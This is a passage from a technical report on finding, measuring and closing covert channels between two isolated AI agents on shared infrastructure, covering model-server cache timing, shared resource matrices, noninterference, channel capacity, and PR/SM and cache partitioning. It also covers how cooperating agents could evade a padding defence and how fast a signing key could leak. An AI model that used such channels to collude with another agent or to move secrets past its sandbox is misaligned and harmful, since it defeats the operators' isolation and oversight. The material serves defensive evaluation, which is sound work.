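Servers can also delay responses. If a server delays only the reply that was sped up by stored text, the requests behind it still finish early, and Sun and Xiao's method kept an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays on every reply had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to reduce the advantage to 0.1. Sun and Xiao report that *Governing the KV Cache* found noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms to be enough in a simulation of an earlier attack.

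*Mirage* (2026) adds padding once a score passes a threshold, and lets the score fall over several minutes. In its test, an attacker choosing among eight possible texts did no better than chance (12.5 per cent), partly because its wrong guesses also entered the cache. Cooperating agents could avoid this problem by using a different text for each bit. The default setting also permits one unpadded test in each waiting period. If that period were five minutes, one pair of agents would need about 21 hours to send the key.

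Sun and Xiao prove that a tenant cannot benefit from other tenants' stored text without some leakage. They describe a design that eliminates this leak by releasing every reply when it would have been released without sharing. The skipped work still frees GPU time for the provider, but the provider has to add padding because it can only estimate how long that work would have taken. They estimate that on a fully loaded server, this padding could use up the saving from one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds. The design does not prevent leakage through the queue, since release times still depend on how much work other tenants send.

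Giving each agent its own model server would remove the shared cache and the shared queue. This requires another copy of the model in GPU memory and leaves capacity unused when an agent is idle, but none of these studies measured that overhead. The router must also keep each agent on its own server. When Sun and Xiao ran two or four servers behind a router that sent each request to the server where its opening was stored, they still recognised texts of 4,096 tokens with an advantage of 0.90 to 0.98.

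If the two servers ran on MIG instances of one GPU, or on two GPUs in one machine, they would still share some of the hardware paths in the table. But A and B could only send prompts and time replies, so they could not run the code that produced those rates. Song and colleagues also tried to detect the activity of a standard vLLM server that moved its cache to host memory in short bursts. Even with their own timing program on a neighbouring GPU, they did no better than chance under four increasingly heavy workloads. They did not test whether a caller could choose prompts that produced a clearer signal.

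## Searching a design for covert channels

Researchers found many of the channels described so far by suspecting one resource and building a test for it. Someone judging a whole sandbox needs to examine everything the partitions share, including resources that nobody suspects. The Multics developers did this by brainstorming. Loepere describes how several people who knew the system's internals met in a room, proposed ways to misuse its mechanisms, and attacked each other's proposals. The team then investigated whether each channel on the resulting list existed.

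Brainstorming depends on who takes part, and an outsider can't repeat it. Gligor rules out undocumented methods because evaluators must be able to rerun the search on test cases they choose. The US criteria of the time required a thorough search for storage channels at class B2, added timing channels at B3, and required formal methods at A1, the highest class.

For each channel, Gligor wants the analyst to identify a variable inside the trusted computing base, the operations that let a sender alter it, and those that let a receiver view it. Reference manuals are the easiest place to look, but they leave out how the system works inside. A design specification has more detail and lets designers remove a channel before they build the system. Source code is the most complete but takes skilled people the longest to analyse.

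### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method turns the search into filling in a table:

1. List every resource that more than one program can read or change, and split it into attributes. A file, for example, has contents, a size and a lock.
2. List the operations that programs can perform.
3. For each attribute and operation, write R if the operation reads (references) the attribute and M if it modifies it. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" point to an R, and "set" and "replace" to an M.
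4. Add indirect reads. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and changes the list of active users. An operation that reads that list might then reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R for the password file too. Repeat this until no new marks appear.
5. Examine every attribute that has both an R and an M.

Gligor assigns a letter to each of the four possible outcomes of the last step. L means the two programs already have a legal way to communicate, so the channel adds nothing. N means the receiver learns nothing useful. S means the sender and receiver are the same program. P means the channel is a potential one, and the analyst must still find a workable sequence of actions for it.

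One of Kemmerer's examples of N is an attribute that records which program locked a file. The write operation checks this attribute, so a program that tries to write can find out whether it holds the lock. If it doesn't, it finds out only that it did not lock the file, which gives it no new information.

### A matrix for the two-agent example

Suppose the company gives both agents read-only access to a directory of software packages, and the host accepts lock requests for those files from either partition. The host stores both virtual disks as growing files on one volume. The proxy limits how many pages B may fetch per day. The model server publishes its current load, which B can view to schedule its work.

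A full matrix would have a column for each operation. The table below gives the same information more compactly by naming the operations that would have an M or an R.

| Attribute | Operations that change it (M) | Operations that read it (R) | Result for A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a package file | None | Read file (A, B) | Discard |
| Lock on a package file | Lock or unlock file (A, B) | Lock file (A, B) | P |
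| Free space on the host's volume | Write to disk (A, B) | Write to disk (A, B) | P |
| B's page count at the proxy | Fetch page (B) | Fetch page (B) | S |
| Length of the model server's queue | Send prompt (A, B) | Update load figure (server); indirectly, view load figure (B) | P |
| Published load figure | Update load figure (server) | View load figure (B) | Discard, but see the queue |

The page count is harmless. It has both marks, but only B can fetch pages, so only B can change the count. This would no longer be true if the company later sent A's package downloads through the same proxy and counted both agents' requests together. The analyst therefore has to revisit the matrix whenever the configuration changes.

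The file lock is a real channel because A can hold it and B can test it. Neither agent can alter a package, so the directory looks safe until the analyst lists the lock as a separate attribute. The agents can synchronise by using the lock on another file to show when the next bit is ready. Kemmerer notes that the synchronising mechanism may itself be a slower channel.

The queue shows why the indirect reads matter. The server calculates the load figure from the queue, so B can view the figure to learn whether A has been sending prompts. Without the indirect reads, the analyst would miss this channel, discarding the queue's length because B can't read it directly and the load figure because A can't set it directly.

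The table covers only the values that operations return. To search for timing channels, Kemmerer adds a clock. His example system has an attribute that records which program is running. A program that reads it learns only that it is itself running, so the attribute is useless as a storage channel. But with a clock, the program can time the wait for its next turn, which another program can vary. In the two-agent example, B can time its own prompts, so "send prompt" would get an R for the queue's length even if the company stopped publishing the load figure.

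### What a matrix can miss

Sources disagree about how much the method helps find timing channels. The UT Austin lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* say that it works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Gligor says that it applies to both in principle but offers no specific help in identifying timing channels. Gligor's description fits Kemmerer's example better, because the clock revealed a channel, but only to an analyst who already understood how the scheduler affected waiting times.

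Kemmerer assumed a single processor that runs only one program at a time, which is a more serious limit for a modern server. There, A and B can run at once on different cores and delay each other's memory accesses. An analyst can add a row for that delay, but only after learning from another source that it exists.

The matrix is also only as complete as the description it is built from. Gligor compared a matrix built from the reference manuals of Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system, with an automated analysis of its source code for the same three variables. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. In an example from Kemmerer, the English specification includes a list of the programs that have a file open but sets no maximum length for it. If the programmers give the list a fixed size, a program might be able to fill it and cause an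 error for others, which creates a channel that was not in the specification.

A row that is too broad causes false alarms. In Unix, the `fork` operation, which starts a new process, changes the system's table of open files by increasing a count in an existing entry. It doesn't use up a new entry, so a sender can't use it to fill the table. An analyst who treats the table as a single attribute will still list `fork` as a way to signal by filling the table. Gligor notes that making the count a separate attribute removes the error.

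### Covert flow trees

A matrix shows that an attribute could carry information, but the analyst still has to work out which operations would transmit it and in what order. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a systematic way to find those sequences.

UC Davis illustrates the method with five operations on a file: lock it, unlock it, check whether it is locked, open it, and check whether anyone has it open. The system refuses to open a locked file. The analyst starts with the goal of sending information through the lock and splits it into two smaller goals, changing the lock and recognising the change, which are both necessary.

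The sender can make the change by locking or unlocking the file. The receiver can recognise the change directly by asking whether the file is locked. It can also do so indirectly by trying to open the file, which adds the receiver to the list of users only if the file is unlocked, and then asking whether the file is open to learn if the attempt succeeded. The analyst keeps dividing each goal until every branch ends in an operation or a failure. If branches form a loop, the analyst sets a limit on how many times to follow it.

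The finished tree yields four sequences:

- lock, then ask whether the file is locked;
- unlock, then ask whether it is locked;
- lock, then try to open it and ask whether it is open;
- unlock, then try to open it and ask whether it is open.

Removing the operation that reports locks would block the direct sequence but not the indirect ones, because the receiver could still learn the same bit by trying to open the file.

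Kemmerer and Porras analysed two example systems and compared the results with those of two accepted techniques. The trees revealed every storage channel the other techniques had found, plus one they had missed. This is encouraging, but two examples are weak evidence that the method would work on a hypervisor with hundreds of operations. The method also starts from the same list of attributes as a matrix, so it can't find a channel through a resource the analyst left out. Some of the sequences it produces are harmless, so a person has to check each one against the policy.

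### Following information through specifications and code

*Information-flow analysis* examines individual statements. The statement `a := b` moves information from *b* to *a*. The statement `if v = k then w := b else w := c` also moves information from *v* to *w*, even though it never copies *v*, because the value of *w* can show which branch ran. A tool can trace these flows through a whole specification or program and try to prove that each one obeys the policy. Any flow it can't prove legal is a possible covert channel.

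This requires a formal specification or source code. According to Gligor, the tool doesn't miss any flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it analyses. But it raises many false alarms. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, one tool left 68 formulas unproven, of which only 14 represented covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

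Most of these alarms come from variables inside the kernel that have no fixed security level. Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, in which an operation on message queues both reads and changes a status field. The operation checks the caller's permissions before either step, and those checks block every illegal flow, but a tool that analyzes only the statements still reports that one process can use the field to signal to another. Later tools took such rules into account. Before they were available, applying a similar method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years.

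Some illegal flows are impossible to use. In Unix, the operations for reading and writing a file call the same internal function, which behaves differently for each. An analysis of that function alone will find flows that occur only during writing, which a program can never trigger by reading a file. The analyst has to find a real sequence of calls that triggers the flow before treating it as a channel.

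UC Davis teaches a narrower search that starts from the kernel's variables. The analyst keeps a variable only if an ordinary program can control how it changes and another program can distinguish at least two of its states. For instance, if a system call always sets a variable to the same value, the caller can't use that call to choose a message. A program may also be able to learn about a variable that the system never returns, such as when an error code depends on its value.

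This search leaves out operations that only administrators can use, because an administrator can leak information directly. Gligor excludes them too. That is sensible when the administrators are trusted people, but a company that lets an agent do maintenance work should include those operations.

Analysing only a formal specification is risky because real systems contain code that the specification doesn't describe. Gligor reports that when the SCOMP team compared the system's code with its specification, a significant amount of the code had no counterpart there, including code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. People considered such code irrelevant to the security policy. IBM's trace buffer belonged to the same category, so a proof about the rest of the hypervisor would not have exposed it.

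A language model could reduce the work of reading source code by drafting the rows of a matrix, listing every function that touches a shared variable, and suggesting sequences of calls for a person to try. These tasks made the classical methods labour-intensive. A model can overlook a variable or report a flow that does not exist, so the company should ask it to cite the relevant line of code for every mark in the matrix, and should confirm each suspected channel with a test program. Finding no channels would be weak evidence of safety, particularly if the same model runs both the search and the agents.

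### Noninterference

The methods so far look for channels one at a time. *Noninterference* is a property that rules them all out at once, within the limits of a model. According to SRI, the research institute where much of the theory originated, one domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards.

Gligor credits Goguen and Meseguer with the first general definition, in 1982. For the two-agent example, let *w* be any sequence of requests to the system, from any partition, that ends with a request from B. Let *B*(*w*) be the response that B receives to this last request. Now delete all of A's requests from the sequence and call the result *w*/*A*. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

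*B*(*w*) = *B*(*w*/*A*)

Under noninterference, B always gets the answer it would have received if A had never done anything. Loepere's disk fails this test because deleting A's request for the last free block changes the answer to B's request. One such sequence of requests is enough to show interference, but a proof of noninterference has to cover every sequence.

There are infinitely many sequences, so analysts use a shortcut called the *unwinding theorem*. They sort the system's possible states into groups, so that B can't tell apart the states within a group. They then prove three things about single steps:

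1. B sees the same thing in every state of a group.
2. If the system carries out the same operation in two states of one group, the two resulting states also belong to one group.
3. An operation by A never moves the system out of its current group.

If all three hold, A's operations can be deleted from any history one at a time without changing what B sees.

UC Davis applies this to the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell design that kept data of different security levels apart. A low-level program couldn't see high-level objects, so states with and without a given high-level object belonged to one group. But if the program tried to create an object with the same name, it failed when the high-level object existed and succeeded when it didn't, which broke the second condition. The system gave no error message, but the program could write a 1 to the object and try to read it back. It got the 1 only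 if it had created the object, so it learned whether the high-level one existed.

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to this design. According to UC Davis, the matrix revealed two channels, one through the level assigned to an object and one through its type. Noninterference is more exact than the matrix, but it needs a formal model of the system's states. Gligor considered it impractical to apply by hand to large systems, and thought it better suited to showing that trusted processes are isolated than to analysing kernels with many shared variables.

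Noninterference avoids the false flows that statement-by-statement analysis produces, but a proof attempt can still fail on a secure system if the analyst groups the states badly. The analyst therefore needs to investigate a failure before calling it a channel. The larger danger is a proof that succeeds because the model leaves something out. If *B*(*w*) contains the data in a response but not the time it took to arrive, A can delay every response without violating the equation. UC Davis calls timing channels much harder to analyse this way, since the model would have to include the order of events.

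### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it performs only basic functions such as managing memory and passing messages, and leaves drivers and file systems to separate programs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, presented a proof that it enforces information-flow security. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C code. This avoids the gap between specification and code that weakened the SCOMP analysis.

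The theorem is a variant of *intransitive* noninterference. Under the ordinary definition, if B may send information to a proxy and the proxy may send it to the web, then B may also send it to the web directly. An intransitive policy can require the information to go through the proxy. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 report from SRI, extended Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference to intransitive policies, which suit a sandbox that uses a guard to inspect traffic.

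The proof also served as a search for covert channels, because Murray and colleagues had to change the kernel before the theorem would hold. Their work specifies how an operator must configure seL4 for the guarantee to apply. If the kernel had contained a trace buffer like IBM's original one, the proof would have failed.

*seL4* states that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Murray and Sewell (2013) removed the assumption about the compiler, but not the others, by matching the C code to the compiled kernel, so that the security theorems apply to the program that actually runs.

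According to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that did the work, the theorem applies only to systems with a single processor core and does not cover timing channels. In the two-agent example, it would support the claim that A's calls to a correctly configured kernel can't change the data that B's calls return. It would not cover a signal sent through a cache or the path to memory, and it would not apply to a server that ran A and B on different cores. The company would have to analyse the model server's queue and stored prompts in another way, because the model server is separate software.

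### Searching hardware by experiment

Processor manufacturers document what each instruction does, but they publish much less about the caches, predictors and queues that determine how long it takes. An analyst can't include a structure in the search if nobody outside the manufacturer knows about it. Gligor wrote in 1993 that a complete analysis should include the hardware, and that there had been little practical work on analyzing it.

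Researchers now test processors from the outside with automated tools. Designs vary, but a typical search for leaks goes like this:

1. The tool generates a short program from random instructions, along with two sets of input data that differ only in something the observer should not learn.
2. It runs the program on each set, starting from the same processor state as nearly as it can.
3. After each run it measures something that an observer could detect, such as which parts of a cache the program disturbed.
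4. If the measurements differ, it repeats both runs to check that the difference wasn't chance.
5. It removes instructions while the difference persists, until the program is small enough for a person to explain.

This tests noninterference on examples. It can show that information leaks, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that nothing leaks. *Guided* tools try to explore more of the design by keeping programs that trigger unusual behaviour and generating variations on them.

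False alarms come from interrupts and other activity that disturb one run but not the other. The tool also needs a model of the leaks its users already expect, because a program that uses secret data as a memory address will always leave traces in the cache. If the model allows too few leaks, the tool keeps reporting the same known effect, and if it allows too many, the tool discards new leaks along with the old ones.

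Searching a design for covert channels takes a lot of testing. The tests in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* ran about seven million programs for each new leak they found, such as the one between virtual machines on AMD's Zen 4. IBM's pseudo-random tests of PR/SM looked for firmware errors instead. A processor can return the right result every time and still leak information through its timing, so a tester looking for leaks has to compare runs.

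For the two-agent example, the company would need a tool that runs different programs in A's partition and compares what B can measure. A tool that looks for side channels varies only the victim's data, but a willing sender can choose its whole program, so there are far more combinations to try.

Short random programs will also miss channels that need a long build-up. For example, a few dozen random instructions are unlikely to bring the page-move counters on Nvidia's GH200 to their threshold. A tester would probably find this channel only by knowing about the counters or by running programs that repeat the same access many times.

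## Measuring a channel and setting a limit

The company probably cannot close every channel it finds. To decide which ones to tolerate, it has to know how fast each can leak data and how much leakage it can accept.

### Capacity

Suppose A sends B binary symbols by loading the memory path for a one and leaving it idle for a zero. A sends *R* symbols per second, and noise flips each one with probability *p*. The capacity in bits per second is

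*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*p*))

where *H* is the *binary entropy*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Here, *H*(*p*) is how uncertain B remains about each symbol after receiving it, if A sends ones and zeros equally often. It is 0 if noise never flips a symbol and 1 if noise flips half of them, because B could then do as well by guessing.

At 1,000 symbols per second with 10 per cent errors, *H*(0.1) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 1,000 × 0.531, or about 531 bits per second. B receives about 900 correct symbols each second but cannot identify them. A therefore has to use almost half of the transmission for redundancy that lets B find and correct the errors.

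Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that suitable codes can bring the rate as close to capacity and the error rate as close to zero as the sender likes, though the codes may be long and complicated. He also showed that no code can reliably exceed capacity. His theory covers channels with other kinds of noise too, using *mutual information*, the average number of bits that B learns from each symbol. Capacity is the highest mutual information that A can achieve by changing how often it sends each symbol.

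### Where the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that every symbol takes the same time, that none go missing, and that the noise is steady.

In many timing channels, a one takes longer to send than a zero. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, consider two programs that take turns on a processor. B's job takes one unit of time if A submits nothing and two units if A submits a job. A message lasting *t* units starts with either a short symbol, which leaves *t* − 1 units, or a long one, which leaves *t* − 2. The number of possible messages is therefore

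*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci sequence, which grows by a factor of about 1.618 per step. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, or 0.694 bits per unit. A reaches this rate by sending the short symbol about 62 per cent of the time. Sending both symbols equally often would give only 0.667 bits per unit.

Noise may affect only one symbol. If a third program submits a job while A is silent, B waits two units and mistakes a zero for a one, but it never mistakes a one for a zero. Moskowitz and colleagues show how to find the capacity of such a channel by solving a three-term equation. If a third program interferes with one in ten of A's silent turns, the capacity falls from 0.694 to about 0.49 bits per unit.

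The time a symbol takes can also depend on the one before it. Millen published a method for this case in 1989, and Gligor applies it to the inode table channel. A can send a zero or a one whether or not the table is full. When the table is full, a zero takes 18.4 ms and a one takes 18 ms. When it is not full, a zero takes 18.2 ms, and a one takes 30 ms because A has to fill the table again. The analyst writes an equation like the one above for each state and solves them together, which gives 47.63 bits per second.

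A simpler formula, which averages the four times, gives 47.28. Gligor prefers Millen's method because it finds the maximum and requires the analyst to define a realistic sequence of operations. But his figures for the secret-directory channel are 0.512 bits per second by Millen's method and 0.572 by averaging. These figures can't both be right for the same measurements, because a channel's maximum rate can't be lower than its rate for random bits. A reviewer should recompute such figures from the measured times.

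The noise also depends on what other programs do. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) describes a machine with one bit of state, which flips whenever any user sends an input. B reads the bit to infer whether A has sent an odd or even number of inputs. If *q* is the probability that the other users send an even number of inputs, the capacity is 1 − *H*(*q*) bits per reading.

When *q* is 0.5, no information gets through, even though the machine fails the test for noninterference. But if B knows what the others sent, it learns a full bit. An attacker who controls a third agent on the server could give B that knowledge or keep the agent quiet, so the company shouldn't rely on other agents for noise.

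Missing and extra symbols, which Maurice and colleagues had to correct for, also complicate measurement. *Capacity estimation of non-synchronous covert channels* (Wang and Lee, 2005) argues that covert channels generally have this problem and that the overhead of overcoming it is not negligible. It finds that reliable communication is possible without synchronisation, but less effective. An estimate that ignores lost symbols is therefore likely to be too high, which is safer than too low when setting a limit.

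Averaging noise that changes over time can cause the opposite error, an underestimate of capacity. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 symbols per second, with no errors for half of each hour and pure noise for the other half. The average error rate is 25 per cent, and the formula gives 189 bits per second. But if A and B can tell when the channel is clear and use only that half hour, they average 500 bits per second over the full hour.

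### A sound test

These calculations need measured times and error rates. A cooperating pair of test programs can provide them:

1. Run a sender in A's partition and a receiver in B's, on the hardware and with the placement that the company will use. Record the configuration and starting state so that others can repeat the test.
2. Have the sender transmit a long random message and log it. A regular pattern might coincide with some periodic activity on the machine.
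3. Have the receiver record a measurement for each symbol without access to the log.
4. Estimate the mutual information between the log and the measurements.
5. Break the link by assigning the measurements to symbols at random, and estimate again. Repeat this many times to find how much apparent information chance alone produces.
6. Run the whole test on an idle machine and on a loaded one.

*Time Protection* (2018), which tests defences built into the seL4 kernel, uses this kind of shuffled control. It shuffles the data 100 times to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for a channel that leaks nothing. An estimate above that interval is evidence of a leak, but an estimate within it doesn't prove that there is no leak, however many samples are taken. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) repeats its no-channel control 1,000 times, and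 *fence.t.s* (2024) also compares its estimates with a zero-leakage bound.

Shuffling won't reveal a fault in the test itself, such as a receiver that can read the sender's log. To check for that, the company can move the sender to another server and repeat the test. Any information that still seems to arrive did not come through the shared hardware.

A very small leak per symbol can still matter if symbols are sent quickly. In one experiment, *Time Protection* measured 0.79 bits per symbol through a shared kernel, at one symbol every 2 ms, or 395 bits per second. After the defence, the estimate was 0.0006 bits per symbol, which the paper calls "closed or negligible" because it is below a threshold of 0.001. But the control's upper limit was only 0.0001, so some leakage probably remained. At 500 symbols per second, the estimated leak is 0.3 bits per second, enough for an ideal code to send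 the signing key in about 14 minutes. Such a code would be hard to build, but a channel below the threshold could still leak the key.

A noisy test can also miss a large channel. In another of the paper's experiments, on an Arm processor, the estimate after the defence was 0.210 bits per symbol. This counted as no evidence of a leak because shuffled data could produce up to 0.237. A tester should therefore report the upper limit from shuffled data along with the result, and collect more samples if that limit is too high to be useful.

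Gligor recommends measuring the maximum rate with only the sender and receiver running, and treating their synchronisation time as zero. Other programs can cut the rate by up to about 75 per cent, but not on every machine or at all times. The company should test the channel both on an idle machine and under load, and compare the higher result with its limit. The loaded test is useful because heavy use may trigger mechanisms that stay inactive on an idle machine, such as a solid-state drive's housekeeping.

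The error rate needs a confidence interval too. If 1,000 of 10,000 test symbols arrive wrong, the 95 per cent interval is about 9.4 to 10.6 per cent, provided the errors are independent. At 1,000 symbols per second, the capacity is then between 512 and 550 bits per second, and the company should use the higher figure. If the errors come in bursts, the interval is wider.

Even a careful test measures only the signalling method the tester tried. The channel might carry more data with better symbols or measurements, so the result is closer to a minimum for its capacity than a maximum. A calculation based on the fastest possible operations gives a maximum, but only if the analyst has found those operations. When the two figures are far apart, the company should plan for the higher one.

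### The 1985 limits

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers include a section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which gives three rates:

| Rate | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Treat the rate as high and don't call the system secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Accept the channel in most environments | Slow channels are deeply embedded in system designs and can be expensive to narrow |
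| Over 0.1 bits per second | Provide a way to audit use of the channel wherever possible | Auditing can detect significant leaks without slowing the system |

The criteria call these rates bandwidths. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that the correct term is capacity, because bandwidth is a separate property of a continuous signal.

The criteria required developers to determine each channel's maximum rate, but the three numbers were only guidance. Gligor supports their intent but finds that no specific policy justifies the values of 1 and 0.1. He argues that a system's designers or evaluators can't set the right limit, because it depends on what the system will process and where. The speed of an old terminal is also a poor guide to how much leakage a company can tolerate today.

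His first example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for an eight-hour session. A channel at 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking a key would take about nine hours. His second is a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. He would accept a channel of 10,000 bits per second there because an hour of sending would leak less than 0.2 per cent of the images and an audit would probably detect the leak.

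The second example depends on someone stopping the leak within hours. But an agent may run for weeks, and at 10,000 bits per second all 10,000 images would leak in about 24 days.

Gligor also considers who could receive the data. He suggests that 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable on a system that handles only secret and top-secret material, because nothing could leak below the secret level. The company in the two-agent example can't rely on this reasoning, because B can access the web.

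### How long a secret takes to leak

The time a secret takes to leak is its size divided by the channel's capacity. The table uses the three rates from 1985, plus 200 kbit/s, which is within the range researchers have measured for shared hardware.

| Secret | 0.1 bit/s | 1 bit/s | 100 bit/s | 200 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit signing key | 43 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 1.3 milliseconds |
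| 100-megabyte repository | 254 years | 25 years | 93 days | 67 minutes |
| One terabyte of data | 2.5 million years | 254,000 years | 2,500 years | 463 days |

No single bandwidth limit suits both the key and the terabyte. A channel at 1 bit per second meets the 1985 guidance for most environments but would leak the key in a few minutes, while a channel 200,000 times faster would need more than a year to leak the terabyte.

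File size can also overstate how much A needs to send. A can read the repository, so it could send only the most valuable part or a summary. A 1,000-character description of a security flaw is about 8,000 bits, which would take a little over two hours to send at 1 bit per second. For data that an agent understands, the company should estimate the shortest message that would cause serious harm.

### Short messages

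Capacity is the highest rate a channel can sustain indefinitely, so it can be misleading for a short secret. In an extreme example from Moskowitz and Kang, a noiseless channel takes 1 tick to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls toward zero, yet it sends four bits in 15 ticks.

That channel wouldn't leak the whole key in one run, because the 41st bit alone would take about a trillion ticks. But if the delays reset whenever the operator restarts agent A, A could send four bits per run and leak the whole key in 64 runs. Moskowitz and Kang describe another zero-capacity channel, which sends 100 bits in its first tick and then carries only noise.

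They propose adding a *small message criterion*, which specifies how many bits may leak, within what time, and how accurately. Accuracy matters for the signing key because an attacker may not need every bit. If B received 216 of the 256 bits and knew which 40 were missing, an attacker could try all of the about one trillion combinations and check each against the company's public key.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a fast, continuous leak would compromise. A server that holds a signing key belongs in the first group.

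The criticism of capacity is stronger for side channels. In *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) accept capacity as a measure for covert channels, but point out that a spy may benefit from a better guess without recovering the whole secret. They prefer *maximal leakage*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can improve the chance of guessing any secret correctly. With 10 per cent errors, B's chance of guessing one random bit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, a factor of 1.8, so the maximal leakage is 0.85 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.53. With 45 per cent errors, maximal leakage is 0.14 bits and capacity is 0.007. If B is spying on an agent that isn't trying to send, capacity could greatly understate the leak.

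### Parallel agents and long runs

Gligor recommends adding channels together when assessing the threat at a particular site, although the 1985 criteria did not call for evaluators to do so. The simplest estimate for channels used in parallel is the sum of their capacities. If 100 copies of A each have the signing key and a partner that can receive at 0.1 bits per second, together they can send 10 bits per second. If each copy sent a different part of the key, the whole key would cross in about 26 seconds. One pair can also use several channels at once, such as a cache, a disk and the model server's queue.

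The sum is too high if the pairs interfere with one another. A hundred pairs that all signal by loading one memory controller would add noise to each other's signals, while pairs on separate servers wouldn't. The company can measure this interference by running several test pairs together.

Leaked bits add up over time. At 0.1 bits per second, one pair of agents can send 259,200 bits in 30 days, enough for about 1,000 signing keys. A rate limit therefore has to come with a limit on how long the agents run or how long the secret remains valuable.

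If the company replaces its signing key every 90 days, all the channels from A to B together would have to carry less than about 0.00003 bits per second to keep the whole key from leaking before it is replaced. *Time Protection* uses a threshold of 0.001 bits per symbol, which at 500 symbols per second is 0.5 bits per second, about 15,000 times that limit. A test with that threshold could not show that a channel was slow enough to protect the key. The company could use a measured rate limit to protect the terabyte, but for the key it would have to remove the channels or keep the key out of A's partition.

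## Removing, narrowing and auditing channels

Once the company has found and measured a channel, it can remove it by ending the sharing that creates it, narrow it so that data crosses more slowly, or leave it open and watch for its use. If the signing key has to stay in A's partition, only removing the channel is enough to protect the key.

### Removing channels by configuration

IBM's *Processor Resource/Systems Manager Planning Guide* (2025) lists the settings for PR/SM's *trusted configuration*, which evaluators examined. A partition with these settings is called *isolated*. Other partitions on the same machine may share resources with each other, but not with an isolated one. IBM warns that any deviation from the list may leave partitions without strict separation.

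The trusted configuration restricts all five of PR/SM's management controls. The table lists the main settings it uses beyond those. IBM explains only some of these settings, so the second column shows how each one applies to the two-agent example. A *channel path* is the route between the machine and its devices.

| Setting | Path from A to B that it closes |
|---|---|
| An isolated partition shares no channel path | A loads the path, and B times its own transfers |
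| Each device and each control unit belongs to one isolated partition | A leaves data in a device or delays B's requests inside the control unit |
| Devices are reset before they move, and devices that keep customer data after a reset normally stay where they are | A leaves a message on a device that B later receives |
| Stored I/O configurations are write-protected, and changes to the running configuration are off | A hides data in a configuration, or changes which devices B has |
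| Workload Manager, which shifts resources between partitions according to demand, is off | A's demand changes how much processor time or I/O B gets |
| Internal networks and links to a coupling facility, a partition that holds data for several others, are off | A sends B data through the machine's memory |

Some of these settings are easy to get wrong. Turning off global performance data should hide A's activity from B, but IBM notes that partitions in the same Workload Manager cluster can still use a special instruction to obtain information about each other, so the administrator has to turn off that access too. The control named "logical partition isolation" has no effect on whether partitions share paths or devices. The I/O configuration determines that, and any of several keywords in it can create sharing. If the administrator shares a path without listing which partitions may use each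 device, every partition on the path can use every device. IBM tells administrators to look for unwanted sharing in the configuration program's reports and to check that the physical cables match the configuration.

IBM acknowledges that shared channel paths "may facilitate some form of covert signaling". For installations that don't consider this a significant threat, it suggests analysing each shared path separately. Covert signaling is the main threat in the two-agent example, so A and B need separate paths.

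*Reserved storage* is spare memory that a partition can claim while it is running. It becomes a covert channel if A and B can claim the same block. On earlier mainframes, the trusted configuration set it to zero for this reason. The 2025 list has no such rule, but the company should still set it to zero. The only drawback is that an administrator can't add memory to a running partition.

The trusted configuration also doesn't require dedicated processors. By default, PR/SM lets a logical processor run for 12.5 to 25 ms at a time, or less if it runs out of work. Suppose A and B alternate on one processor in turns of 12.5 ms, and A sends one bit per turn by working or going idle. A can then send about 40 bits per second, enough to leak the signing key in about six seconds. Capping B's processor time would not reliably stop this, because a cap limits how much time B gets but doesn't determine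 when B gets it. IBM notes that a capped partition can use its allowance quickly and then have to wait.

The US Defense Department is stricter on this point. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes configuration rules for the department's mainframes. One rule, *Central processors must be restricted for classified/restricted Logical Partitions (LPARs)* (2024), requires dedicated processors for classified partitions and rates a violation as high severity. Another, *On Classified Systems the Processor Resource/Systems Manager (PR/SM) must not allow access* (2024), requires administrators to turn off global performance data and rates a violation as medium severity. DISA's stated concerns are unauthorised access and the corruption or loss of data, and neither rule mentions covert channels. But the first also stops classified partitions from taking turns with others on a processor,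 and the second hides the load figures.

If the company followed both IBM's list and DISA's rules, A and B would share only the machine's outer caches and its path to memory, and no setting on either list divides those.

### Dividing caches in space

An operating system or hypervisor can divide a cache between partitions by *page colouring*, which means controlling which pages of physical memory each partition gets. In a large cache, some of the address bits that choose the set also identify the page, so the choice of page limits which sets its data can occupy. Pages that map to the same group of sets have the same *colour*. If A and B have no colours in common, neither can evict the other's data.

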